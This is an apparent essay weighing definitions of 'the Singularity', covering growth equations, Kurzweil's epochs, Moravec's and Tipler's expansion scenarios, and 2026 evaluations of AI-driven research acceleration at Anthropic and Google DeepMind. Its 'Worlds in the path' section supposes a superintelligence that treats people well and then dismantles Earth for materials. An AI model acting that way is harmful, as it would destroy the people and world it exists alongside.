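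If the rate of progress doubles every ten years, it doubles ten times in a century, so each century brings 1,024 times as much progress as the last. That agrees with Kurzweil's "one thousand times greater". The totals are somewhat lower than his, at about 14 years of progress at the 2000 rate for the twentieth century and 14,800 for the twenty-first. Under the same assumption, the pace in 2050 would be only 32 times the pace in 2000, which is fast but not the "essentially vertical" growth he expects before the middle of the century. He bases that expectation on computing, where he thinks the exponent is itself growing exponentially.

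Kurzweil says that the growth rates will stay finite, and will seem to tear history apart only to people who have not enhanced themselves. His definition therefore depends on the observer, much as Vinge's barrier did. But while Vinge expected his extrapolations to stop working at the Singularity, Kurzweil extrapolates past it. He predicts that by 2100 the nonbiological part of human intelligence will be trillions of trillions of times more powerful than unaided human intelligence, and he describes a final epoch in which intelligence spreads from Earth through the universe. One of the epigraphs in his chapter supports Vinge's view, though. In it, the writer Michael Anissimov says that he cannot begin to predict what follows once a transhuman intelligence starts improving itself.

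Kurzweil has not reliably predicted particular inventions by extrapolating from smooth curves. He wrote that in the 2020s manufacturing devices based on nanotechnology would make almost any physical product from cheap raw materials. The decade has three years left, and nobody has built anything like that. This suggests that "the pace of technological change" covers several different paces, though one missing invention doesn't refute a trend in computing. Computer chips improved enormously while molecular manufacturing barely advanced, and Kurzweil's definition has no rule for averaging their rates of progress.

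### Growth with and without a finite date

The word "singularity" suggests that a curve goes to infinity. Whether the curve does so depends on how the growth rate changes as the quantity gets larger. Let x be some measure of technology or intelligence that starts at 1 and at first grows by 2 per cent a year.

In exponential growth, a quantity grows by the same percentage every year. For example, the equation dx/dt = kx with k = 0.02 per year has the solution x = e^(0.02t) if x starts at 1. The quantity doubles about every 35 years and reaches nearly 500 million after a thousand years, but it remains finite at every date.

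In hyperbolic growth, the percentage rises in proportion to x, so a system that is twice as large also grows at twice the percentage rate. The equation becomes dx/dt = kx². Dividing by x² and integrating gives 1/x₀ − 1/x = kt, where x₀ is the starting value, and rearranging gives

x = x₀ / (1 − k·x₀·t).

The denominator reaches zero at t = 1/(k·x₀), which is 50 years when x₀ = 1 and k = 0.02 per year. Infinitely many doublings fit into those 50 years because each takes half as long as the one before. The first takes 25 years, the next 12.5, the next 6.25, and all of them together take exactly 50.

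| Years from start | Exponential, dx/dt = 0.02x | Hyperbolic, dx/dt = 0.02x² |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 25 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 40 | 2.23 | 5 |
| 45 | 2.46 | 10 |
| 49 | 2.66 | 50 |
| 49.9 | 2.71 | 500 |
| 50 | 2.72 | no value |

A real machine would run out of energy or materials, so it would stop following the right-hand column at some point before year 50. Still, the equation for hyperbolic growth gives a specific date at which x becomes infinite, and the equation for exponential growth doesn't. An exponential curve also lacks the "knee of the curve" that Kurzweil describes as the stage at which the trend becomes noticeable. If you plot x over 200 years instead of 100, and rescale the vertical axis to fit, the apparent bend moves to the right. Anyone who defines the Singularity by exponential growth therefore has to choose a threshold, and somebody else may reasonably choose another.

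The standard objection to runaway growth is that easy improvements run out. The equations show how fast they would have to run out to prevent it. Hyperbolic growth assumes that the next 1 per cent of improvement takes the same amount of work at every level of capability, so a researcher who is twice as capable achieves it in half the time. If instead every doubling of capability makes the next 1 per cent twice as hard, the two effects cancel and growth is only exponential. If each doubling makes it more than twice as hard, growth is slower than exponential. At 2.8 times as hard, for example, x would take a hundred years to reach 4.

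If each doubling makes the next 1 per cent even slightly less than twice as hard, the curve still goes to infinity at a finite date, but that date may be remote. With the same starting rate and a difficulty that rises 1.9 times per doubling, it is about 680 years away. This would be a mathematical singularity, but nobody living through its first few centuries would notice it. An exponential that grew tenfold every year would transform the world within a decade, yet it would never reach infinity. The shape of the curve is therefore a poor guide to whether Kurzweil's definition applies.

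The reply to the objection is that the supply of researchers can also grow. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) describes how new ideas became harder to find, but AI companies hired more people and bought more computers, and the two trends roughly offset each other. A company can add AI systems faster than human staff, because it can run as many copies as it has chips for. If AI does more of the research as it improves, the amount of research work may rise faster than the difficulty of finding new ideas. Whether it will depends on how quickly each grows, which Good's argument doesn't establish.

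### Three schools and nine meanings

Yudkowsky (2007) complained that people were mashing different ideas into "Singularity paste". He separated the ideas into three schools and distinguished a core claim from a stronger one in each.

| School | Core claim | Strong claim |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating Change (Kurzweil) | Technology feeds on itself, so the future will bring more change than the past did | Change follows smooth curves, so people can date new technologies in advance |
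| Event Horizon (Vinge) | Technology will soon improve on human intelligence and make the future very strange | Only a mind at least as clever could know what a greater mind would do, so the future is absolutely unpredictable |
| Intelligence Explosion (Good, Yudkowsky) | Minds that improve minds create positive feedback | Each improvement triggers more than one further improvement of similar size, until physics sets a limit |

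The core claims support one another, but the strong claims conflict. A person could consistently believe that technology accelerates, that it will produce greater minds, and that those minds will improve themselves. Yudkowsky gives the example of someone who extends Moore's Law past the arrival of smarter-than-human machines to predict what 2099 will be like. This person has to assume that greater minds will make progress no faster than human engineers did, which contradicts the strong Intelligence Explosion claim, and that outsiders can forecast what those minds will achieve, which contradicts the strong Event Horizon claim.

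The threshold in the explosion school works as it does in a nuclear chain reaction. If each improvement leads on average to 0.9 others, a single improvement produces a total of ten, counting itself, before the process dies out. If the average is 1.1, the fiftieth round alone contains more than a hundred improvements. Small differences in the average matter a great deal near one, so even an expert with a good estimate of it might not know which side of the threshold the world was on.

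Yudkowsky dismissed definitions that came without an argument. His example was the Inflection Point, the moment when technology develops at its fastest, just before it begins to slow down. He asked what would make that moment interesting apart from its definition. Anders Sandberg had already included it among three types of singularity, which Damien Broderick, one of the commentators Hanson recruited, described in 1998. In the Transcension, people change into something more than human and unknowable. The Inflexion Point is where the S-shaped curve of progress begins to level off. The Wall, or Prediction Horizon, is the date after which people can't predict or understand much of what happens.

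The Transcension and the Wall are compatible, though either could occur alone. Sandberg thought the Transcension was the most dangerous of the three ideas, because people tend to end the discussion by claiming that nobody can know anything about the world afterwards. The Inflexion Point fits badly with the Wall because it would make the future easier to forecast. The standard S-shaped curve is symmetrical about its midpoint, so anyone who knew that the midpoint had arrived could sketch the rest of the curve. The Inflexion Point is also a very easy definition to meet, since railways and the telegraph each had one.

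Sandberg's later survey of models, which found nine meanings, covers all of these. Five describe growth: accelerating change, technology that improves itself, the intelligence explosion, the inflexion point and progress that becomes infinite. He also lists a "complexity disaster", in which growing interconnection makes society more productive but less stable until a crisis occurs. The other three are the emergence of superintelligence, the prediction horizon, and a phase transition to a new form of organisation. Only a few pairs exclude each other outright. For instance, progress in a given quantity can't both level off and go to infinity. Most of the others could happen in the same century, which is probably why people use one word for them, but they could happen decades apart.

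### Measurements from 2026

One advantage of growth definitions over Vinge's is that people can compare them with data. Altman's remark in July that the world was already in the Singularity is easiest to test if he meant a growth process, which should appear first in AI research.

The most direct test of the curves is Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026). The researchers took four measures of AI capability and fitted eight curves to each, from a straight line to a hyperbola they labelled a "singularity" model. They fitted each curve to the earlier data and checked how well it predicted the later data. On three of the measures, progress had clearly sped up, and the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for older models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose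 two to three times as steeply. On the fourth measure, a set of unusual programming tasks with only five attempts allowed, a single straight line did best.

Several of the other accelerating curves predicted almost as well, so the test couldn't exclude them. It found that progress had shifted to a faster rate, which can be described without a curve that goes to infinity. The three measures that sped up also rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers and companies can use those checks to train their models. Progress elsewhere may have been slower.

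METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, provided evidence of feedback. METR is a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave it access to internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at the company for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, a broader claim than METR's.

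The estimate comes mainly from an index that combines scores from many tests. Since October 2025 the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowers the figure to 1.4. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that the evaluators were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and that other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

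Outsiders can't check much of this. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence its staff found most informative, and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could see a single jump with one new model and no other change in pace. The evidence for a sustained acceleration comes from the unreleased models.

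Google DeepMind had come to the opposite conclusion about itself a month earlier. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", though it also found that AI is automating some parts of the research while humans remain involved. Decrypt reported in "Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet..." (October 2026) that the company's internal capability index had risen steadily, and that Google attributed its new model's above-trend score to more computing power and organisational investment.

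The two findings could both be right, since they concern different companies. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, has a simple model that helps to explain how. Progress comes from training on more computers as well as from better software, and better software depends on computers for experiments as well as on researchers' labour. She estimates that to double overall progress, AI has to make software improve 2 to 3 times as fast, which requires researchers to work 4 to 9 times as fast. In her model, researchers who worked one and a half times as fast would raise overall progress by only about 11 to 15 per cent, so a company could automate much of its research with little change in its index.

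Google's position may also have changed since. Morris (2026), an interview from late November, is headlined *«ديب مايند»: نماذجنا للذكاء الاصطناعي تطور نفسها* ("DeepMind: our AI models are developing themselves"). "Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases" (The News International, November 2026) reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of the lab, had called such self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains. A remark in an interview is weaker evidence than an index, but it makes October's finding harder to rely on.

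Anthropic has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress", which is met when the company observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI as the plausible cause. In an amended securities filing of 10 November, the company said it had met this threshold because of what it expected from future models. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) had found it plausible that models from July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Both thresholds are for deciding on precautions, and neither is a definition of the Singularity.

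To meet Good's definition, Anthropic would have to show more than a doubling of the rate of progress. The index behaves roughly like a logarithm, so steady exponential growth in the resources behind a model appears as a straight line. A single upward bend means a faster exponential, whereas in an explosion the line should keep bending. The curve would resemble Good's process if progress rose to twice the old rate in a year, four times in the next six months and eight times in the three months after that, and if the extra speed remained after subtracting the effect of new chips and new staff. The process would also have to continue until it produced an ultraintelligent machine. Cotra notes that even staying at twice the old rate requires more and more help from AI, because faster research uses up the easy improvements sooner. According to Mowshowitz, METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing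 returns that would prevent further acceleration, though Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

Google would have to show a first bend in its index before anyone could look for a second. The index would have to rise above the old trend by more than the extra computing power explains, and the gap would have to widen as Google's models improved.

A total's growth can also speed up without any feedback. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and at an annualised 8 times in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing 3 to 4 times a year and Anthropic about 10 times, and Anthropic's share of the total was rising. Suppose one company starts with revenue of 9 that triples every year, and another starts with revenue of 1 that grows tenfold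 every year. Their combined revenue grows 3.7 times in the first year, 4.9 in the second and 6.9 in the third, approaching but never exceeding tenfold, even though neither company's growth rate has changed.

Kurzweil's definition requires a change in human life so deep that people can't reverse it, and no benchmark measures that. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* mentions economic models in which automated research compresses many years of progress into months. Five years of progress in six months would be ten times the current pace, compared with METR's figure of two times. Even at ten times, Kurzweil's Singularity would begin only when the results were used outside the laboratory and changed how people live, and an index of test scores could keep rising for some time before then. The index may also become less useful when people need it most. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities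 are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned later in November that the abilities most relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure.

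## The case for counting expansion and mass conversion

A definition based on growth doesn't have to say where the growth ends up, but Kurzweil expected intelligence to take over the matter of the whole universe. His 2005 book contains support for the view that the expanding sphere in the opening scenario is the Singularity, or the main part of it, but the book is inconsistent on this point.

### Kurzweil's six epochs

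In the first chapter, Kurzweil divides the history of the universe into six epochs, each building on how the previous one handled information.

| Epoch | Name | Where the information is |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Physics and chemistry | The structure of atoms |
| 2 | Biology | DNA |
| 3 | Brains | Neural patterns |
| 4 | Technology | Designs for hardware and software |
| 5 | Merger of technology and human intelligence | Technology that has absorbed the methods of biology |
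| 6 | The universe wakes up | Matter and energy throughout the universe |

In Kurzweil's sixth epoch, intelligence reorganises the matter and energy around it to provide "an optimal level of computation", and spreads out from Earth. He calls this saturation. In the interview *The technology of universal intelligence*, Kurzweil (2003) said that the expanding intelligence would convert and absorb everything it met. In Edge's *The Intelligent Universe*, he expected it to grow inward first, with engineers working with finer and finer structures until they meet a barrier at scales smaller than an atom, which pushes the expansion outward.

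Two passages in the chapter treat saturation as part of the Singularity. In one, Kurzweil writes that the Singularity will begin with the fifth epoch and "will spread from Earth to the rest of the universe" in the sixth. On this wording, the sixth epoch is a continuation of the same Singularity. The other passage lists the principles that the Singularity "involves". Near the end of the list, the entire universe becomes saturated with intelligence, and the next paragraph begins, "This, then, is the Singularity."

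But when Kurzweil describes the sixth epoch itself, he says that intelligence will begin to saturate the matter around it "In the aftermath of the Singularity", which implies that the saturation follows the Singularity and isn't part of it. He also calls the transformed universe "the ultimate destiny of the Singularity", which again implies that it comes later.

The later chapters of Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* mostly treat expansion through the universe as the Singularity's aftermath. He sets the date at 2045 because he expects the machine intelligence created that year to be a billion times as powerful as all human intelligence today. He rejects the early 2030s, when machines would only match human brains, because that would not yet be "a profound expansion of our intelligence". Neither date requires converting a planet's mass. But three chapters later, he calls engineering the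 universe "the goal of the Singularity".

In the *Epilogue*, Kurzweil asks how singular the Singularity is. He answers that even it has a limit, because the whole universe could support only about 10⁹⁰ calculations per second. But he speculates that if future intelligence could create and colonise other universes, it could exceed any finite level, which is "exactly what we can say for singularities in mathematical functions". This may be the best passage in the book for someone who wants to include the expansion, since only expansion would make the Singularity a singularity in the mathematical sense. On the next page, though, his example of something beyond the Singularity's event horizon is the civilisation of 2099, which by his own estimates could still run on the matter and energy of the Solar System.

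Kurzweil was clearer in *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024). He describes people connecting their brains to AI and expanding their intelligence enormously, and writes, "This event is what I mean by the Singularity." He lists the conversion of ordinary matter into computronium separately, as the sixth epoch. So he expects something like the sphere, but on balance he places it after the Singularity.

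### Reasons to rebuild the planets

Kurzweil presents saturation as the end of a long trend. Moravec (1992), in *Pigs in Cyberspace*, gives it an economic cause. He argues that human bodies suit Earth, so robots will settle space instead. At first they get richer by claiming raw land, as homesteaders did. But as the settled region grows, geometry alone makes the frontier a smaller share of it. The outermost light-year contains 27 per cent of the volume of a ball ten light-years in radius, but only 1.5 per cent of the much larger sphere in the opening scenario. Most robots then have no new land nearby, and they can outdo their competitors only by getting more use out of the matter they already have.

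Moravec compares this to the miniaturisation that had made computers a trillion times as powerful as mechanical calculators. The refinement continues until every bit of activity in the inhabited part of the universe is a meaningful computation, and the region has become a "cyberspace". He imagines programs there paying for memory and computing time with what they make or discover. Some do the equivalent of manual labour by converting undeveloped regions. He thinks human minds that moved into this economy would do badly, like a person in a deep-diving suit among acrobatic dolphins, and that many would replace one part of themselves after another until nothing human remained.

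He also estimates how much room there would be. He puts a human mind, with a simulated body and surroundings, at 10¹⁸ bits, so a city of a million people needs 10²⁴. If every hundred atoms stored one bit, the roughly 10⁵⁶ atoms he counts in the Solar System would hold 10³⁰ such cities, far more than there are stars in the visible universe. Nearly all of those atoms are in the Sun, so the builders would have to take the Sun apart too. For the visible universe he gets 10⁵¹ cities, though his figures multiply to 10⁵².

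Even a fully converted region would keep changing as its inhabitants learned to think faster. A radio message takes about 1.3 seconds to reach the Moon. That wait would feel like more than twenty minutes to a mind a thousand times as fast as a person's, and the Moon would seem much further away. Moravec's cyberspace can therefore grow, as its inhabitants experience it, without gaining territory, which makes it hard to say when the conversion is finished.

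Competition would also explain why the machines build computers and not Bostrom's park benches, because a machine that used its matter for benches would soon lose it to a neighbour. But the superintelligence in the opening scenario may not have any neighbours. Moravec gives a good reason to think that mass conversion could be the largest event in history, but he doesn't give one for calling it the Singularity. He never uses that word in the essay, and the change he describes is gradual, with no particular moment at which it happens.

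Yudkowsky did use the word. In his contribution to the 1998 replies to Vinge, he wrote that he wouldn't be surprised if the next day brought "the last sunrise before the Earth and Sun are reshaped into computing elements". He thought ordinary matter was extremely wasteful. A simple calculation gives the path of a basketball in flight, yet the ball contains an enormous number of particles that could all be computing something. A superintelligence could simulate the ball with a tiny part of that capacity and use the rest for other purposes. Yudkowsky saw no reason it would ever go back to using a real one.

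He called that last sunrise the "Final Dawn" and also used the phrase as a name for the second stage of the Singularity, so he partly named the event after what would happen to the Sun. But he also gave a definition: "Runaway positive feedback defines the Singularity." The second stage is an intelligence explosion, which he thought could take a fraction of a second. Light takes more than eight minutes to travel from the Earth to the Sun, so on that timing the Singularity would be over before anything the AI did could affect the Sun. Bostrom, in the same collection, thought there might be a singularity even without the technology to turn the Earth into a giant computer.

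### Tipler's Omega Point

The physicist Frank Tipler also predicts that life will fill the universe, and his theory ends in a singularity, so it is easy to confuse with these forecasts. But his singularity is the kind that cosmologists study. In *Intelligent Life in Cosmology*, Tipler (2007) defines the Omega Point as a final singularity without event horizons, the single point at which a collapsing universe ends. In his theory, life must first gain control of the whole universe so that it can steer the collapse and keep every region in contact with the others. Light could then circle the shrinking universe infinitely many times before the end. Tipler argues that the number of experiences is the right measure of time there, and by that measure life's future would be endless.

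In this theory the expansion comes first and the singularity last, at the end of the universe. Nothing in the opening scenario would make the universe collapse. Astronomers have also found that the universe's expansion is speeding up, which Tipler failed to predict. In an interview published in Horgan's *Is the Omega Point Ironic Science?* (2024), he called this "The worst mistake of my life!", but he still maintains that life will learn to control the acceleration and that known physics requires a final collapse. *Colonising the Galaxies*, a critical paper on the theory, mentions people who wondered whether it was an elaborate joke. Even if Tipler is right, the Omega Point does not affect what we should call events in the next few centuries.

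### Three arguments from the effects

None of these writers clearly defines the Singularity as the expansion, so anyone who wants to do so has to argue for it. There are three main arguments:

1. People should judge an event with a name like "the Singularity" by the size of its effects, and the expansion is by far the largest of them.
2. Anyone with a good enough telescope can check whether planets have disappeared, but nobody can measure whether something is incomprehensible.
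3. For anyone in its path, the arrival of the expansion is the moment when their world ends or changes.

Estimates of computing power support the first argument. Kurzweil's machines of 2045 would perform about 10³⁵ calculations per second and a saturated universe 10⁹⁰, so the year he chose for the Singularity would bring only one part in 10⁵⁵ of the eventual total. Moravec's cities support the argument too, because if he is even roughly right, nearly everyone who ever lives will live after the conversion, inside computers made from planets and stars. Those people might find it odd to reserve the word "Singularity" for the creation of the first superintelligent machine.

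This definition gives a cause the name of its effect. Defining the Industrial Revolution by railways, which were among its most conspicuous products, would make the same mistake. The first intercity railway, from Liverpool to Manchester, opened in 1830. According to Merchants and Mechanics' *The Industrial Revolution* (2018), a summary of work by the economic historian Joel Mokyr, the usual dates for the revolution are 1760 to 1830. A definition by railways would therefore start the revolution around the year it is usually said to have ended, and would leave out the steam engines and ironworks that made railways possible.

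Historians do date revolutions by their effects, though. Thomas Newcomen built his steam engine in 1712, and John Kay patented the flying shuttle, which sped up weaving, in 1733. Both inventions can reasonably be called causes of the Industrial Revolution, yet, as *Merchants and Mechanics* points out, the usual starting date excludes them. Mokyr, in *Long Term Growth and Technological Change*, reports an apparent consensus that the term refers to the start of sustained growth in output per person, although people still dispute its precise meaning. The changes North lists in *The Industrial Revolution Reconsidered* are all effects: population growth (from about 800 million people in 1750 to more than 4 billion by 1980), an unprecedented standard of living, and the decline of agriculture as the main economic activity in the West.

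Defining the Singularity by its effects is therefore reasonable. But the consensus Mokyr describes is about when growth started, and historians don't date the Industrial Revolution from the year growth peaked or the year it reached the last country. If they dated the Singularity the same way, they would look for the first large effects of greater-than-human minds, such as a jump in the pace of invention, which would appear on Earth before the first probe left.

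Definitions based on an event's effects can also be fragile. When economic historians lowered their estimates of early British growth, some social historians concluded that England had had no industrial revolution before 1832, even though the history of its inventions had not changed.

A more modest version of the argument avoids the railway objection. In this version, the Singularity begins with greater minds, but the expansion is its main part, just as most of a house fire may burn outside the kitchen where it started. This fits Kurzweil's remark about spreading from Earth and keeps the cause of the expansion in the definition. Its weakness is that the event has no natural end. The expanding sphere holds roughly eight times as many stars each time its age doubles, so at any point most of the Singularity would still be to come. Kurzweil thought that saturation might take billions of years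 if nothing can travel faster than light, which fits poorly with his definition of the Singularity as a period of very rapid change.

### What an astronomer could check

The second argument works well against people who define the Singularity as the point where the world becomes incomprehensible. People differ in what they can comprehend, and someone who is baffled today can't prove that a better explanation wouldn't help. It is much easier to agree on whether a planet is missing. Kurzweil uses this kind of evidence when he argues that there are probably no civilisations more advanced than ours, noting that "our solar system has not yet been turned into someone else's computer". Nobody could make a comparable observation about distant minds, since a superintelligence that stayed on its home planet and did mathematics might be impossible to detect from here.

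The more matter the builders used, the easier the conversion would be to see. Kurzweil calculates that 0.01 per cent of the universe's mass and energy would be enough for 10⁸⁶ calculations per second. In the Solar System, 0.01 per cent of the mass is about 33 times the mass of the Earth, or roughly Uranus and Neptune together. People on Earth would notice if two planets disappeared, but an astronomer at another star might not. Anyone who defines the Singularity by mass conversion therefore has to say how much conversion is enough. Definitions based on exponential growth have the same problem.

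The argument is weaker against Vinge's definition, which rests on greater-than-human minds, because people can test a mind by giving it problems that no human has solved. Even where expansion is easier to observe, it may only be an effect of superintelligence, and seeing it would not be enough to identify the cause. Through a telescope, a superintelligence's probes might look identical to simple self-copying machines with no greater mind behind them.

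### Worlds in the path

For the third argument, suppose a civilisation lives a hundred light-years from Earth and has never heard of the engineers or their machine. Two hundred years after the launch, the probes arrive and start dismantling its planets. It would be strange to tell the inhabitants that the Singularity happened two centuries ago and that this is only one of its consequences. The catastrophe for the Taíno people of the Caribbean began when Columbus arrived in 1492, and it made no difference to them when Europeans had learned to build ocean-going ships.

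Something similar could happen on Earth. Yudkowsky said in 1998 that he didn't know whether Singularities improve the species that start them or "disassemble us for spare atoms". If a superintelligence treated people well for ten years and then began taking the planet apart for materials, people would have good reason to consider that date more important than the date the superintelligence first appeared.

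Still, what matters most to the victims doesn't settle what the word refers to. On 26 December 2004 an earthquake off Sumatra raised a tsunami that reached Sri Lanka about two hours later. People in Sri Lanka remember the day for the wave, which was the disaster there, but they don't say that the earthquake happened when the wave arrived. The wave reached each beach at a different time, and the expansion would likewise reach each star in its own year. If "the Singularity" meant the expansion's arrival, it would have about a hundred thousand dates in the opening scenario, and most of them would mark the arrival of machines at a place where nobody lived.

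Perhaps nobody lives at any of them. If Kurzweil is right that there are probably no other civilisations, the sphere could spread for centuries without ending anyone's world. Only people on Earth would be in its path, and he expects the machines to spare them because the biosphere accounts for less than a millionth of the matter and energy in the Solar System. In his account, life on Earth changes when people merge with their technology, and the machines start converting other stars later, far from Earth.

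## The case for dividing or dropping the term

The argument about the sphere may be partly an argument about a word. Bostrom complained in his 1998 comment on Vinge that different authors meant different things by "the singularity", and that sometimes a single author did. He found at least three claims under the one name:

- Verticality: at some point in time, technology begins to develop extremely fast.
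- Superintelligence: somebody creates artificial intelligence greater than human intelligence.
- Unpredictability: there is a point in time beyond which we can predict nothing, except perhaps what follows directly from physics.

Any of these could happen without the others. If each new machine took a century to design the next, the world would have superintelligence without verticality. Human engineers with excellent tools might produce verticality without superintelligence. A nuclear war could make the next decade impossible to foresee, even if there were no superintelligence or verticality. The three claims can therefore be true or false in eight combinations, and anyone who uses the word "Singularity" has to decide which of them it covers.

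Bostrom picked out one of the eight, in which the first two claims hold and the third fails. Suppose engineers build a superintelligence, industry grows a thousandfold in a few years, and someone who published a forecast of all this in advance turns out to be right. We could say that there was no Singularity, or that there was one and Vinge had described it wrongly. Bostrom called this "a purely verbal question" because both descriptions fit the same events. No observation could favour one over the other.

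Bostrom (1997) had already given his own preference a year earlier in *Re: Black Goo*, a mailing-list reply to Dan Clemmensen, who defined the Singularity as the point past which prediction becomes meaningless. Bostrom objected that this definition made the Singularity relative to a particular observer at a particular moment. If he found a way to predict something meaningful about the future of intelligence, the Singularity would not occur for him, even while computing power exploded around him. He suggested calling the failure of prediction "the horizon" and keeping "singularity" for the explosion.

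Bostrom's 1998 comment seems to follow the same preference. He ruled out a singularity from nanotechnology alone because engineers would need several years to design most of the products, but he accepted that superintelligence alone could cause one because important features of the world could change in a very short time. Both judgments depend on speed, so he was apparently still treating verticality as essential.

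Bostrom's three claims don't include expansion through space. He expected the superintelligence "resulting from the singularity" to expand, which places the expansion after the singularity. Counting it as part of the Singularity would require a fourth claim.

Dividing the word doesn't guarantee agreement about the parts, either. Michael Nielsen, a physicist who took part in the same exchange, also found three hypotheses in Vinge's concept, but his first was that AI would come to dominate every area of life in which human superiority had mattered. That is much stronger than Bostrom's second claim. Nielsen pointed out that Richard Feynman never ran for President, and a machine could likewise outthink everyone without wanting to run anything.

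### Surge, horizon, transcendence

Three other contributors wanted a different name, and each was worried about a different mistake. The philosopher Max More expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". He thought people were too quick to assume that greater minds would transform the world within days or weeks of arriving. A very fast mind would still have to wait for the results of experiments, raise money and get slower people and organisations to cooperate. As evidence, More pointed out that companies had used computers for decades before anyone saw much improvement in productivity. He thought superintelligence might arrive suddenly, but its effects would still be continuous.

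More had meant "the Surge" to replace "the Singularity", but it soon became one of the older term's meanings. In *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity* (2002), Kurzweil asked More to define the Singularity, and More offered three versions: a wall, or prediction horizon; Moravec's version, in which machines race ahead and humans have no guaranteed place; and the Surge, a fast but continuous transition that people might pass through in stages. Kurzweil liked the Surge because it fitted his exponential curves, whereas he thought a wall implied infinite change.

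By 1998 Alexander Chislenko no longer believed that the Singularity would come at a single point in time. The idea had thrilled him in the early 1970s, when his father, a theoretical biologist, drew him a graph of the evolution of complex systems, from galaxies to recent technology. The doubling times fell on a straight line that met the axis at 2030. Chislenko came to prefer the term "Concept Horizon" because it implies an observer, many possible points of entry and a position that keeps moving. For most people, he wrote, the point had already come, since they had never understood the system they lived in and would be about equally confused by whatever followed.

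"Concept Horizon" is a good name for unpredictability, but it can't replace "Singularity" because a concept horizon doesn't require superintelligence. A farmer who is baffled by the financial markets, for example, has reached one.

Chislenko's comment also contains a warning for people who define the Singularity by growth. He thought that everyone watches whichever quantity is about to peak: first population, then energy consumption, then expansion into space, and then computer memory and speed. He had once worked out with his son how soon the boy would be as tall as a giraffe if his height kept doubling every five years. If Chislenko was right about these shifts in attention, someone choosing a definition in the 1960s might well have centred it on spaceflight, and someone choosing today will probably centre it on AI.

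Peter McCluskey worried about the mathematical connotations of "singularity". He thought the word did some good by jolting people out of the assumption that change is slow and steady, but that it also encouraged people with apocalyptic leanings to expect a vertical jump. He suggested "the transcendence" or "the transcension" instead. Vinge liked "the transcendence" because it doesn't suggest that anything blows up to infinity, but he thought its greatest weakness might be that people associate transcendence with religion.

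"Transcension" has quite a serious weakness as a replacement for "Singularity", because it sounds even more like salvation. Sandberg had used the word for the version of the idea he considered most dangerous, and More told Kurzweil that the Singularity already risked becoming a "Future Rapture", a salvation that excuses people from responsibility for the future. More knew of advocates of longer life who apparently didn't exercise or eat healthily, because they hoped medicine would cure ageing in time. Kurzweil replied that perhaps the religions had hijacked the Singularity. The new name would probably have made this problem worse. Vinge never adopted it, and in 2005 he was still explaining to an audience that "Singularity" need not imply infinity.

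### Hanson's complaint

Hanson had tried to avoid the problem without dividing or renaming the term, by getting everyone to discuss Vinge's concept. Yudkowsky (1998), in *Re: Singularity: Human AI to superhuman*, quotes him as wanting to avoid "this elephant that becomes all things to all people". On 16 September Hanson gave up, in the message where he reduced Vinge's concept to "big changes will come when we get superhumans". He began it "O.K. Uncle." and also complained that Vinge was unwilling to elaborate on or defend his opinions about timing and speed.

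Hanson was looking for a theory he could criticise, and Vinge's definition isn't one. But a definition that explains little can still help people decide which events count as the Singularity. With Hanson's summary, they can do so almost entirely from the word "superhumans", which specifies what to look for. The phrase "big changes" adds little, since electricity brought big changes too.

Yudkowsky thought that Hanson should be studying the Singularity itself rather than Vinge's definition of it. He wrote that Hanson treated the Singularity as a concept in Vinge's mind, while he himself saw it as a real event that happens to a civilisation. In his view, Vinge had not invented it and was merely "the person who noticed it".

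Nobody can point to an event that hasn't happened yet, so Yudkowsky had to identify his Singularity by description. He gave four features: greater than human intelligence, unknowability, a change in the basic rules, and positive feedback. If a future event has only three of them, somebody will have to decide whether it counts as the Singularity, which is again Bostrom's verbal question.

### Banning the word

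Chalmers (2011), in *Verbal Disputes*, describes a way to find out how much of an argument is about words. His first example, from the philosopher William James, is a man who walks around a tree while a squirrel on the trunk moves to keep the trunk between them. Everyone agrees about where the man and the squirrel go, but whether the man goes round the squirrel depends on what "going round" means. He does if it means being north of the squirrel, then east, south and west, but not if it means being in front of the squirrel, then to its right, behind it and to its left, because the squirrel faces him the whole time.

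Chalmers calls a dispute verbal when people disagree about what a term means and their argument arises wholly from that disagreement. His test has three steps:

1. Ban the disputed term, along with any undisputed synonyms.
2. Look for a sentence in the remaining vocabulary that the parties still disagree about, and whose settlement would settle at least part of the original argument.
3. If there is such a sentence, and the disagreement over it isn't verbal too, the argument was at least partly about facts or values. If there isn't one, it was almost certainly verbal.

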